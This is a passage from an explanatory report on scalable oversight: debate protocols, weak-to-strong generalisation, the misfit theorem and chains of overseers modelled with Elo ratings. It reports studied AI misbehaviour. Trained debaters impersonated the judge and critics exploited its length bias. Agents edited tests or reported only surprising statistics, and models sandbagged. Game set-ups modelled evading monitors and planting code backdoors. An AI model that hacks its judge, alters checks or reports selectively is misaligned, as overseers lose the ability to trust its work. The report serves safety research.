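In prover-estimator debate, the critic, now called the estimator, gives each part of the argument a probability of being true instead of naming the false part. The prover then has to pick a part where it thinks the estimate is wrong, and the debate continues there. A prover that can't tell which of its own claims is false has no way to pick out a bad estimate.

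The guarantee covers questions that can be broken into parts so that small errors about the parts don't overturn the conclusion. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) points out two limits even for these questions. Training would make the debaters honest on all but a small fraction of questions, but it doesn't guarantee honesty on any particular one. The critic can beat any given dishonest strategy, but its best strategy may depend on the opponent's in complicated ways, which makes the critic harder to train.

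Their replacement, published in October, fixes both problems for the same class of questions. A claim's author breaks it into parts. The critic can then show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts, in which case the author loses, or choose a part to examine further.

Their example is a claim supported by a majority of published papers, but the same arithmetic applies to the 99 experiments in the technical report. Suppose the report says the method worked in 66 of them, when it actually worked in fewer than half. At most 49 succeeded, so at least 17 of the 66 reported successes are false. A critic that picks one of the 66 at random has a more than one in four chance of finding a false one. Now suppose the report says the method worked in only 50 of the 99. A single false entry would reverse the majority, and the critic might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new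 rules, the critic can object to such a fragile argument without finding the error.

Li and colleagues call the measure of fragility ρ (rho), which is about 4 in the first case. If each part has to be broken down again, through d levels, the critic has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of catching a lie on each attempt. If each claim splits into 99 parts at each of three levels, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom, too many to read. But each attempt has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, so about 290 attempts, each ending in one human judgment, would catch it with 99% probability.

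Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on these questions if it treats human judgment as a black box, which it can consult but not look inside. Rejecting fragile arguments is sensible when the steps depend on fuzzy judgments, but a developer who followed this rule strictly would also have to reject many sound arguments, including mathematical proofs, since one false step ruins a proof.

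The theory of debate offers more help with limited human time than with human error. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the human effort a debate requires as the smallest number of bits of the transcript that a judge must inspect to decide correctly, and concludes that complex tasks may need only minimal human judgment. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists the assumptions a developer would have to defend before citing debate as evidence that a system is safe, including that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough. A judge with a systematic bias breaks that assumption, and a debater trained to win has an incentive to find the bias.

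### One good critic

Early experiments often gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped judges in this situation. The same year, Zachary Kenton's team at Google DeepMind tested debate on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, and found smaller and less consistent gains. Some of the earlier benefit probably came from debaters quoting the hidden text. Quotes are not much help to an overseer who has the whole text but can't follow it.

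In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a judge who can see everything. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers a computer could check. A stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the debate condition, the judge also heard from a critic, which said whether it agreed with the answer and why. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge heard only from the proposer. The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

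| Stronger model → judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) | Judge did its own checking: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
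| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The last column comes from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the correct verdict. In the three pairings that gained, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the objections. Because every pairing met both conditions or neither, we can't tell from this experiment how much each one matters. Elasky and colleagues also warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

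Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. In the successful pairings, the share they accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Accepting a wrong answer is the more serious mistake in training because it rewards the model for being wrong, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, the judges in the successful pairings gave the same verdict 94 to 99% of the time. For a developer who only wants an answer checked, a single independent critique seems a better choice than a full debate. However, the critics could still miss the same errors as the proposer, and they mostly erred by approving wrong answers.

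### When the debaters are training to win

Elasky and colleagues did not train their models on the judge's verdicts. Such training gives the debaters many thousands of chances to learn what misleads the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that stayed fixed. In one version, the judge saw only the model's solution. In the other, a second copy of the model, also in training, first argued that the solution was wrong. The researchers used the correct answers to measure results, but not in training.

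Without a critic, the model learned to cheat the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or the critic, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% for a model trained directly on correct answers, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last figures. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but with the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak. This matters more in practice because a developer with no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

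The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it won almost every time by writing longer and longer critiques, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with limits of up to 150 words, but these also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. They think debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players.

A rebuttal round added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, but it helped in this study when the researchers deliberately weakened the judge. The weakened judge with a rebuttal round was nearly as accurate as the normal judge without one. Critics facing the weakened judge still invented quotations and used capital letters for emphasis.

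The researchers also told the solver to give wrong answers, but training led it back to solving the problems correctly, presumably because that was an easier way to win. This is mildly reassuring, but an instruction in a prompt is much easier to overcome than a hidden objective acquired in training, which Kenton and colleagues left to test later.

### Cooperation instead of combat

If rewarding debaters for persuasion is the trouble, they could work out the answer together instead. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions where two strong models disagreed and one was right. In a debate, each model had to defend its original answer. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the crux, the specific point their disagreement depended on, and could change their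 answers. A much weaker model then gave the final answer.

Averaged over all conditions, these judges were right 19.6% of the time without help and 49.2% after a debate. Since one of the two models was always right, picking between their answers at random would have scored 50%. Disagreement resolution reached 62.1% and beat debate in 10 of 12 conditions.

I think the comparison with debate makes this result look better than it is. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and when they agreed, the judge that the researchers examined adopted their answer 605 times out of 607, so the two models were effectively making the decision. The better model in each pair was right 64.6% of the time before any discussion, slightly more than after it, although an overseer wouldn't necessarily know which model that was. When judges read arguments that the two models had produced without interacting,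 they were right 57.0% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the two models are honest, and warn of "agreement traps", in which both models settle on the same wrong answer. A judge who accepts whatever the models agree on can't tell an agreement trap from a correct answer. The method may well improve the answers people get from models they already trust, but it gives little protection against models they don't trust.

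### People as judges

The original proposals had a human judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement on an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject, such as supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants held a false general belief about the subject. One group then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another group instead questioned a single model arguing for one side, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which isn't a significant change.

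AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (a drop just short of statistical significance), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also instructed models to start with true or false beliefs, to imitate the human participants. Across both set-ups, three of ten tests on commercial models showed a significant gain.

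The title therefore oversimplifies a little. Some AI judges did benefit, and the commercial ones had much less room to improve than people did. The human result is also modest, because people who are right 58% of the time would still provide a poor training signal. Groups did better. When the researchers combined the participants' votes and gave confident people more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

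Discussion among AI judges could make their verdicts less accurate. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in a wrong minority switched to the right answer 8.6% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed models from several companies, where 11.1% switched to the wrong answer and 27.8% to the right one. Carro and colleagues read the result from the Claude panels as a possible challenge to the idea that lies are harder to defend than to refute, since the judges seemed to follow the majority whether or not it was correct.

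A person judging a strong system also usually knows that it is strong. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that a version of GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and asked them to assess its answers to hard questions. Showing them arguments for both possible answers helped when the model was wrong, but didn't help overall. In a second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in those answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more optimistic experiment and found that people had probably done well partly because they knew things that the model didn't, an advantage that overseers will lose as models improve.

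### When is checking easier than producing?

All three methods assume that judging work takes less ability than doing it. Leike and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, though only for "many tasks", and support it with an analogy to complexity theory. Finding a round trip that visits every point of a large network exactly once can take an enormous search, but anyone can check a proposed trip by following it. Other problems also have solutions that are easier to check than to find, including mathematical proofs written so that a computer can check every step.

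Checking an answer is no easier than producing it when the answer is a bare yes or no. If a technical report contained only the word "yes", the overseer would have to redo the research to check it. Leike and colleagues reply that checking becomes easier again once the overseer asks for an explanation, since a good explanation is typically easier to follow than to devise. But a bad explanation can also be easy to follow.

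Elasky and colleagues directly measured whether checking is easier than solving for code and logic. Models that solved 60 to 74% of the problems judged 76 to 91% of proposed answers correctly. Some of that difference is automatic, because a checker that approved every answer would be right about as often as the solver. Still, the models' checking beat that baseline in every pairing, including the two in which debate didn't help. So checking can be easier than solving for a strong model without being enough for oversight, because the weaker judge may be unable to do either.

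Recognizing an error is also different from convincing someone else of it. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with the correct answers available. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but improved only slowly at persuading the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were hard to change or inconsistent.

In programming, how easily work can be checked depends on how good the tests are, and Li and colleagues note that AI systems have learned to pass tests by editing them. In empirical research, the finished paper may not contain what a checker needs. Li and colleagues give the example of an agent that calculates hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then reports only the most surprising. Every number in the paper can be correct, so the reader would need a record of everything the agent tried to see the problem. Some work can't be checked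 soon enough to be useful. Christiano and colleagues mention economic policy, where a person might need several years of growth figures to judge a decision. Kenton and colleagues expect a judge to find it harder to separate sound reasoning from flattery or plausible talk on questions of values than in mathematics.

Some claims about a report are much easier to check than others. A researcher can confirm in five minutes that page 212 leaves out the crashed runs. No single page can confirm that the report leaves out nothing important, so the researcher can only ask critics to look for omissions and see whether they find any. A critic that is a copy of the author may overlook the crashed runs for the same reason the author did.

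## Can a strong model learn the right behaviour from a weaker teacher?

Debate and amplification are meant to improve an overseer's judgments before anyone trains a model on them. Another approach is to train the model on the judgments even though many will be wrong. If a safety researcher grades a thousand technical reports and gets two hundred wrong, the grades still contain plenty of information about what a sound report looks like. A model that understands soundness better than the researcher does might learn what the researcher was trying to pick out, and grade the next thousand more accurately than the researcher did. OpenAI's Superalignment team called this effect weak-to-strong generalisation, and in December 2023 it published the experiment that most later work copies.

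### A small model in place of a person

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) had no superhuman model for people to supervise, so they used a small language model to supervise a much larger one. They trained the small model, the teacher, on correct answers to half of a task's training questions. The teacher then labelled the other half, and they trained the large model, the student, only on those labels, including the mistaken ones. They also trained a separate copy of the large model on correct answers and used its accuracy as the ceiling, meaning how well the student could have done with perfect supervision.

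Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student is right 72% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, the student has closed 12 points of a 20-point gap, so the PGR is 0.6, or 60%. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0.

A student is trained to copy its teacher, so it isn't obvious why any student should score above 0. Burns and colleagues' explanation is that a large model has already learned most of what it needs in pretraining, so the labels only have to indicate which part of that knowledge the task requires. Suppose a teacher sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and gets one in five wrong at random. Nothing in the reviews predicts which labels are wrong, so the student's best guess about any review is still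 the correct label.

### Results on language, chess and preferences

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. Burns and colleagues gave them three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 language benchmarks on subjects such as ethics and common sense, rewritten as yes-or-no questions. The second was finding the best move in chess puzzles. The third was predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people had preferred, as a reward model does.

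| Task | PGR with plain training | What helped most | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss | Median rose from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, above 40% for some narrow gaps | Training in steps | Higher, especially for larger students |
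| ChatGPT preferences | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Practice on the conversations first, without the preference labels | Rose by roughly 10 to 20 points |

Students beat their teachers in almost every pairing. But the results were worst for predicting human preferences, the task closest to real alignment work, and Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They also measured only how accurately the student predicted those preferences. In actual RLHF, another model would then be trained to score highly with that student, and the judges in Kenton and colleagues' debate experiments lost much of their accuracy under similar pressure.

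PGR can also make a student look better than it is, because it compares the student only with the teacher and the ceiling. In chess, some students beat their very weak teachers but did worse than the same large model did with no extra training.

### Letting the student disagree

Under plain training, students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. The confidence loss in the table reduces this copying by giving the student's own opinion some weight in the answer it trains towards:

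target = (1 − α) × teacher's probability + α × student's own verdict

The student's verdict is its own probability converted to yes (1) or no (0). Suppose the teacher gives a claim a 30% chance of being true and the student gives it 80%. Training on the teacher's labels alone would pull the student's estimate towards 30%. With α at 0.75, the value Burns and colleagues used for their largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 82.5%, so the student's estimate barely changes. They raised α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, which gives the teacher's labels more influence while the student is learning what the task is.

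The method strengthens the student's existing predictions, including the wrong ones. It did slightly worse than plain training when the student was small. It also needs a rough estimate of how many answers should be "yes", because the cut-off for a yes verdict depends on it. Burns and colleagues consider this practical only for questions with a few possible answers.

Training in steps is a small-scale version of the chain in which each AI helps align the next. The smallest chess model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled new puzzles for the next, through two intermediate sizes up to the final student. Accuracy kept rising with the size of the final student under this method, but stopped improving when the weak teacher supervised much larger students directly. In preliminary tests, though, the steps helped only a little on the language benchmarks and not at all on preferences.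 This makes sense because a wider gap between teacher and student hadn't lowered the performance gap recovered (PGR) on those tasks. Small steps can therefore help when the size of that gap limits the student's performance, but they don't improve a weak training signal.

### How the methods have held up

Preferences are still difficult for these methods. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two Anthropic researchers reached a PGR of 23% on chat preferences by hand-tuning four earlier methods, a result that AI agents later far surpassed. When the team tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

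A good score on one dataset may also be a poor guide to performance on another. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on weak labels from one collection of preferences and tested them on similar collections, such as a second set of harmlessness ratings. One student with plain training beat its teacher by 1.48 points on familiar data and by 0.52 points on an unfamiliar set. Another, trained with the confidence loss, had a PGR of 1,537.5% on familiar data but did a net 0.39 points worse than its teacher on unfamiliar data. PGR divides the student's gain over its teacher by the gap between teacher and ceiling, so it becomes meaningless when that gap is tiny. If the ceiling is 0.1 points above the teacher, a student that gains 1.5 points has a PGR of 1,500%.

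Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels overwrites general knowledge with the quirks of one dataset. They added a penalty that grows as the student's internal representations move away from those of the pretrained model. This gave the best or joint-best result in 41 of 60 comparisons, though one student still did 2.61 points worse than its teacher on an unfamiliar dataset.

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found that some weak labels harm the student, so they trained a classifier to recognise questions the strong model could already answer and used the model's own answers for those. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) used several teachers, and the students typically gave the most weight to the best one without being shown which was most accurate. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*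 reports that weak supervision can also restore much of the performance of models trained to underperform on purpose, though not under all conditions.

### The misfit theorem

All these students had to end up disagreeing with their teachers in order to beat them. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a precise relation between the disagreement and the improvement. Their theorem concerns tasks where the answer is a number, such as how soluble a molecule is. The distance between two models is the average squared difference between their answers, and a model's error is its distance from the truth. Under certain conditions,

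student's error ≤ teacher's error − distance between student and teacher

Charikar and colleagues call the difference between the trained student and its teacher the misfit. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20.

The theorem requires that the student be able to express the true function, and that training find the closest match to the teacher's labels among all the functions the student can express. The set of those functions must also be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is in the set too. The set is convex when developers freeze a network and train only its final, linear layer.

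The proof can be drawn as a picture in which everything the student can express is a region with no dents, with the truth inside it and the teacher outside. Training puts the student at the point of the region nearest the teacher. If the angle at that point between the line to the teacher and the line to the truth were less than 90 degrees, a small step towards the truth would also bring the student closer to the teacher. That step would stay inside the region, because it has no dents, so the student couldn't have been at the nearest point. The angle must therefore be at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is then at least the squared distance from student to teacher plus the squared distance from student to truth, which is the inequality above rearranged.

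A two-dimensional example shows where the improvement comes from. The truth is at (0, 0), the teacher is at (1, 2), and the student can only represent points on the horizontal axis. The student learns the point on that axis nearest the teacher, which is (1, 0). The teacher's squared error is 1² + 2² = 5, the misfit (the squared distance between student and teacher) is 4, and the student's squared error is 1. The student keeps the horizontal part of the teacher's error but loses the vertical part, which it can't represent. Li and Cai (2026) show in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that this holds generally for students that learn by this kind of projection. Because these students inherit in full any error they can represent, a teacher with a large error that the student can't represent can be more useful than a more accurate teacher.

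A student that agrees with its teacher about everything makes exactly the same mistakes, so it has gained nothing and its PGR is 0, whether or not the theorem's conditions hold. When they do hold, the student improves on its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree.

Charikar and colleagues found gains close to the misfit in synthetic data and in predictions of molecular properties. In one set of molecular tests, they compared eight students with different teachers and picked the one for which the teacher's error minus the misfit was smallest. That student had the lowest true error of the eight, but its error was 1.07, above the exact theorem's limit of 0.90. A second version of the theorem adds error terms because real students see limited data and may not be able to represent the true function.

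### Other ways of measuring error

Language models mostly train with cross-entropy, an error measure for probabilities that the squared-error theorem doesn't cover. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to a large family of error measures that includes cross-entropy. The student must still come from a convex set that contains the truth, and it must minimise its divergence from the teacher in the opposite direction from normal training. Because divergence between probabilities isn't symmetric, the result doesn't directly describe the usual way of training a student.

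Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, removed the need for convexity and for a student that can express the truth. In exchange, their bound adds a leftover term to the student's error:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + leftover

This guarantees an improvement only if the misfit is larger than the leftover. The leftover disappears when the student's answers match a certain average over the many teachers that could have produced that student. The teachers' individual quirks cancel out in this average. It is usually impractical to compute, but combining several teachers approximates it.

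The size of the possible improvement depends heavily on the set-up. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) derive a student error for one type of simplified network that scales as the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error would cut the student's to about a quarter. They also identify conditions under which the student improves more slowly or not at all.

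### When disagreement makes things worse

Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the model with the better representation of the data taught the worse one. The teacher's labels were then nearly correct, and the student was usually wrong where it departed from them. The misfit between the two now measured how much accuracy the student had lost, but no one could have detected this from the size of the misfit alone.

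Li and Cai constructed two imaginary worlds in which the questions, the teacher's labels and the student's answers are the same, but the true answers differ. The squared distance between student and teacher is exactly 1 in both. The student's error is lower than the teacher's in one world (8.25 compared with 11.25) and higher in the other (4.25 compared with 3.25). The student can't fully express the truth in either world, so Charikar's theorem doesn't apply. A developer couldn't work out which world they were in from any amount of unlabelled data.

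With some correct labels, a developer could find out whether a student that disagrees with its teachers is improving on them. Li and Cai calculate how many labels this takes. The number depends on how many relevant differences between the teachers remain unresolved, which can be far smaller than the complexity of the student. This is hopeful for oversight, because a developer who can't check every technical report could still check a few dozen properly.

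### Mistakes with a pattern

The film reviews were an easy case because the teacher's mistakes were random. Suppose instead that a teacher grading technical reports never checks for omitted crashed runs, so it approves every report with this fault. A capable student can then learn the rule "approve whatever this teacher would approve", which fits the labels perfectly, while "approve sound reports" fits them only with many exceptions.

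Burns and colleagues saw signs of this. When the gap between teacher and student was wide, the student's accuracy on preferences often rose at first, then began to fall before it had finished one pass through the training data, because it learned the task first and the teacher's errors later. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 points to the PGR on preferences and 15 on the language benchmarks, but finding that moment requires correct answers. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a similar sequence in small image-recognition networks with plenty of data. The student corrects the teacher's labels early on, but too much further training can undo the benefit.

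More weak labels don't solve this problem, since they contain the same pattern. In the mathematical model in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the student improves and then levels off at a point set by the teacher's bias. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for linear regression. The student can filter out the teacher's noise, but if the teacher is missing part of the problem's structure, the student may match the teacher by discarding things it could have learned.

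### Small models are not people

In 2023, Burns and colleagues reported the encouraging result that larger students copied their teachers' mistakes less than smaller students did, but this may not carry over to human teachers. A large model has read an enormous amount of human writing but very little by small, error-prone language models, so those models' mistakes are unfamiliar and apparently hard to imitate. A superhuman model would probably be very good at predicting which reports a busy reviewer will approve, and imitating the reviewer could be the easiest way for it to fit the labels. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that their set-up may make the results look too good, and they suggest checking whether today's strongest models respond in the same way to labels from much less knowledgeable people, such as eight-year-olds.

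The other main difference is that the student may have seen the answers during training. Simple science questions like those in the benchmarks almost certainly appear in a large model's pretraining text, along with human explanations. The teacher's labels then only have to bring out what the student already learned from people's writing. If no human can answer a question, nobody has written the answer down, so a superhuman model's knowledge of it, if it has any, may be harder to bring out.

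Burns and colleagues tested this objection with image models that had learned from pictures without labels. The teacher, an older network called AlexNet, named the object in a picture correctly 56.6% of the time. One student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, and another reached 60.7%, against a ceiling of 63.7%. These are PGRs of 41.5% and 57.8%, so a student can beat its teacher without having seen labelled answers. The test answers only part of the objection, because the pictures show things people can recognise, and the students only had to sort them into categories people had already defined.

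The student must already have learned something relevant. Yao and colleagues ran the experiment on hundreds of pretraining snapshots from two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo. Students from early in pretraining failed to beat their teachers, and the ability appeared fairly abruptly later. So weak labels might teach a model to report honestly on its own work if it already represents the difference between an honest report and a convincing one. They are much less likely to help with a question the model has no good answer to, such as whether a new training method will still work on its successors. A developer also couldn't measure the PGR on such a question, because calculating the ceiling in the formula requires correct answers.

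## What happens to errors along a chain of overseers?

If system A helps to align B, and B then helps to align C, a mistake at one step can spoil every step after it. In the simplest model, each step succeeds independently with probability p, so a chain of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. If each step works 95% of the time, a ten-step chain works only about 60% of the time. For that chain to work 90% of the time, each step would have to work about 99% of the time.

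If p were fixed, as this model assumes, a developer should use as few steps as possible. But an overseer does better when the system it oversees is only slightly more capable, so p rises as the gap between them shrinks. Adding a step creates one more chance to fail, but it also narrows the gap at every other step. Whether the extra step is worth adding depends on how quickly p rises.

### Rating overseers like chess players

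Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this. They treat each step as a game between an overseer and a stronger opponent that is trying to defeat the oversight. Each player has an Elo rating, the scale used for chess players, and the difference between the ratings gives the overseer's chance of winning:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

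Players with equal ratings each win half the time. An overseer with a 400-point lead wins about 91% of the time.

A generally capable model may still be poor at a particular game, so each model has a general rating and two task ratings, one for playing the overseer and one for playing the opponent. The general rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Engels and colleagues relate each task rating to the general rating with a line in three pieces. The task rating is flat below some level of general ability, just as toddlers lose at chess however bright they are. It is flat again above a second, higher level, just as two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. Between the two levels it rises in a straight line, and the slope is the increase in task rating for each extra point of general rating.

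In a chain, the overseer has to win every game, and each opponent it beats becomes the trusted overseer in the next one. The chance that the whole chain works is the product

P(n) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose both slopes are 1, so that a general point buys one task point in either role. Let G be the gap in general rating between the first overseer and the final system, and let D be the gap between their task ratings. At equal general ability the opponent's task rating differs from the overseer's by D − G, and each opponent also has a head start of G/n from being more capable. The product becomes

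P(n) = (1 + 10^((D − G + G/n) / 400))^(−n)

If the general gap is 400 and the task gap is 0, the final system is far more capable overall than the first overseer, but it is only as good at defeating oversight as that overseer is at providing it.

| Steps | General gap at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 200 | 76.0% | 57.7% |
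| 3 | 133 | 82.3% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 100 | 84.9% | 52.0% |
| 10 | 40 | 88.8% | 30.6% |

Two steps work best in this game. An overseer loses one time in eleven even to an opponent no more capable than itself, so smaller steps can never push p above 91%. Beyond two steps, adding another game reduces the chance that every overseer wins by more than the narrower gaps increase it.

With equal slopes, a single step is always best when D is at least as large as G, meaning that the opponent has even odds or better against an equally capable overseer. The overseer then has a less than even chance at every step, and adding steps lowers the overall chance of success. If both gaps are 400, one step succeeds 9.1% of the time and two steps 5.8%. A single step can also be best when the overseer has a slight edge over an equally capable opponent. With D at 300 and G at 400, one step succeeds about 15% of the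 time and two steps 13%. When the game overwhelmingly favours the overseer, the best number of steps approaches one step per 174 points of general gap.

So a chain can extend an advantage that overseers already have over their equals, but it can't create one.

### Success rates in four games

To find realistic slopes, Engels and colleagues had language models play four games against one another. They then used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a general gap of 400 points when each game used its best number of steps.

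| Game | What it stands for | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | A judge deciding which of two persuasive systems is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | A group identifying a hidden deceiver through conversation | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer checking a program for a deliberately planted fault | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor containing an AI in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Oversight in Debate has nearly stopped working across a gap of that size. Its 51.7% looks much safer than the results in the other games, but a judge who picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. More capable models were better judges in Debate but not more successful debaters, which is encouraging. In Backdoor Code, opponents gained more from general ability than overseers did, because stronger models more often produced a planted fault that worked.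 Reviewers caught working faults about as often regardless of which model had written them.

I would put little weight on the exact percentages. The strongest and weakest models in the study are only 274 points apart on Chatbot Arena, so a gap of 400 is outside the range the study observed. The strongest was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025. The opponents were ordinary models prompted to act as adversaries, and training might have produced more persistent ones. Every game also tested a single step of oversight, and no overseen model became the next overseer, so the results for chains were calculated from the formula and not tested.

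### When one step affects the next

The formula also assumes that the steps are independent, and Engels and colleagues warn that dependence between real steps could make errors either compound or shrink. Without the assumption, the chance that two steps both succeed is

P(both) = P(first succeeds) × P(second succeeds, given that the first did)

In the two-step chain above, each step worked 76% of the time. Suppose both steps rely on the same testing method, which fails only on certain kinds of model. A success at the first step is a sign that this developer's models aren't among those kinds, so the second step is more likely to succeed too. If the second step's chance of success rises to 90%, the chain's rises from 58% to 68%. If the two steps always fail together, the chain works 76% of the time.

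Shared failures have the opposite effect on Dung and Mai's ten safety techniques. Those techniques back each other up, so only one has to work, and it is disastrous if they all fail together. A chain needs every step to work, so it does better when its steps fail in the same cases. Within each step, though, a developer will usually have several checks that back each other up, and shared failures among those checks are as harmful as they are for Dung and Mai's techniques.

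Dependence can also lower the product. B might pass every test despite an unnoticed blind spot, and its chance of overseeing C properly might then be 60% instead of 76%. The chain's chance of success would fall to 46%. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes how this could get worse with each round. If developers revise an evaluator using outputs it previously selected, the revision may reinforce its existing blind spots.

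Over a long chain, the trend in p, the chance that each step succeeds, matters more than its starting value. If p stays at 95%, a ten-step chain succeeds 60% of the time. If p starts at 95% and drops two points at each step, the chain succeeds 22% of the time. If each system improves the methods enough to halve the next step's failure rate, the chain succeeds about 90% of the time, and adding more steps barely lowers that. Supporters of automated alignment research are in effect betting on this last case.

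### A chain on chess puzzles

A few researchers have run real chains on tasks with known answers. The OpenAI experiment on weak teachers found that intermediate models helped with chess puzzles. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) built a similar chain and added a filter. Their first teacher, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, solved only 6.9% of the puzzles. A small separate network used the teacher's internal activations to estimate whether each answer was correct, and the student trained only on the highest-scoring answers. The student then became the teacher for a larger model, and so on up to one with 14 billion parameters.

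With the filter, the final model in the chain solved 48.2% of the test puzzles, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest teacher's answers. Without the filter, the chain reached 39.1% and direct training 38.1%. Errors didn't compound in either chain, but the intermediate steps added 4.1 percentage points with the filter and only 1.0 without it. In a separate test of single-step training, about 95% of the answers that the filter kept were correct.

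The filter had to learn from puzzles with known solutions, and it worked less well when Uzunoğlu and colleagues moved it to a different kind of task. No model in the chain was trying to mislead its student. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary mistakes needn't multiply when developers can recognise many of them, but it provides little evidence about flaws that nobody knows how to label.

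### How unrelated data can carry a trait

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's traits from data unrelated to those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning. Filtering out bad answers can therefore fail, because it only catches harm that is visible in the answers.

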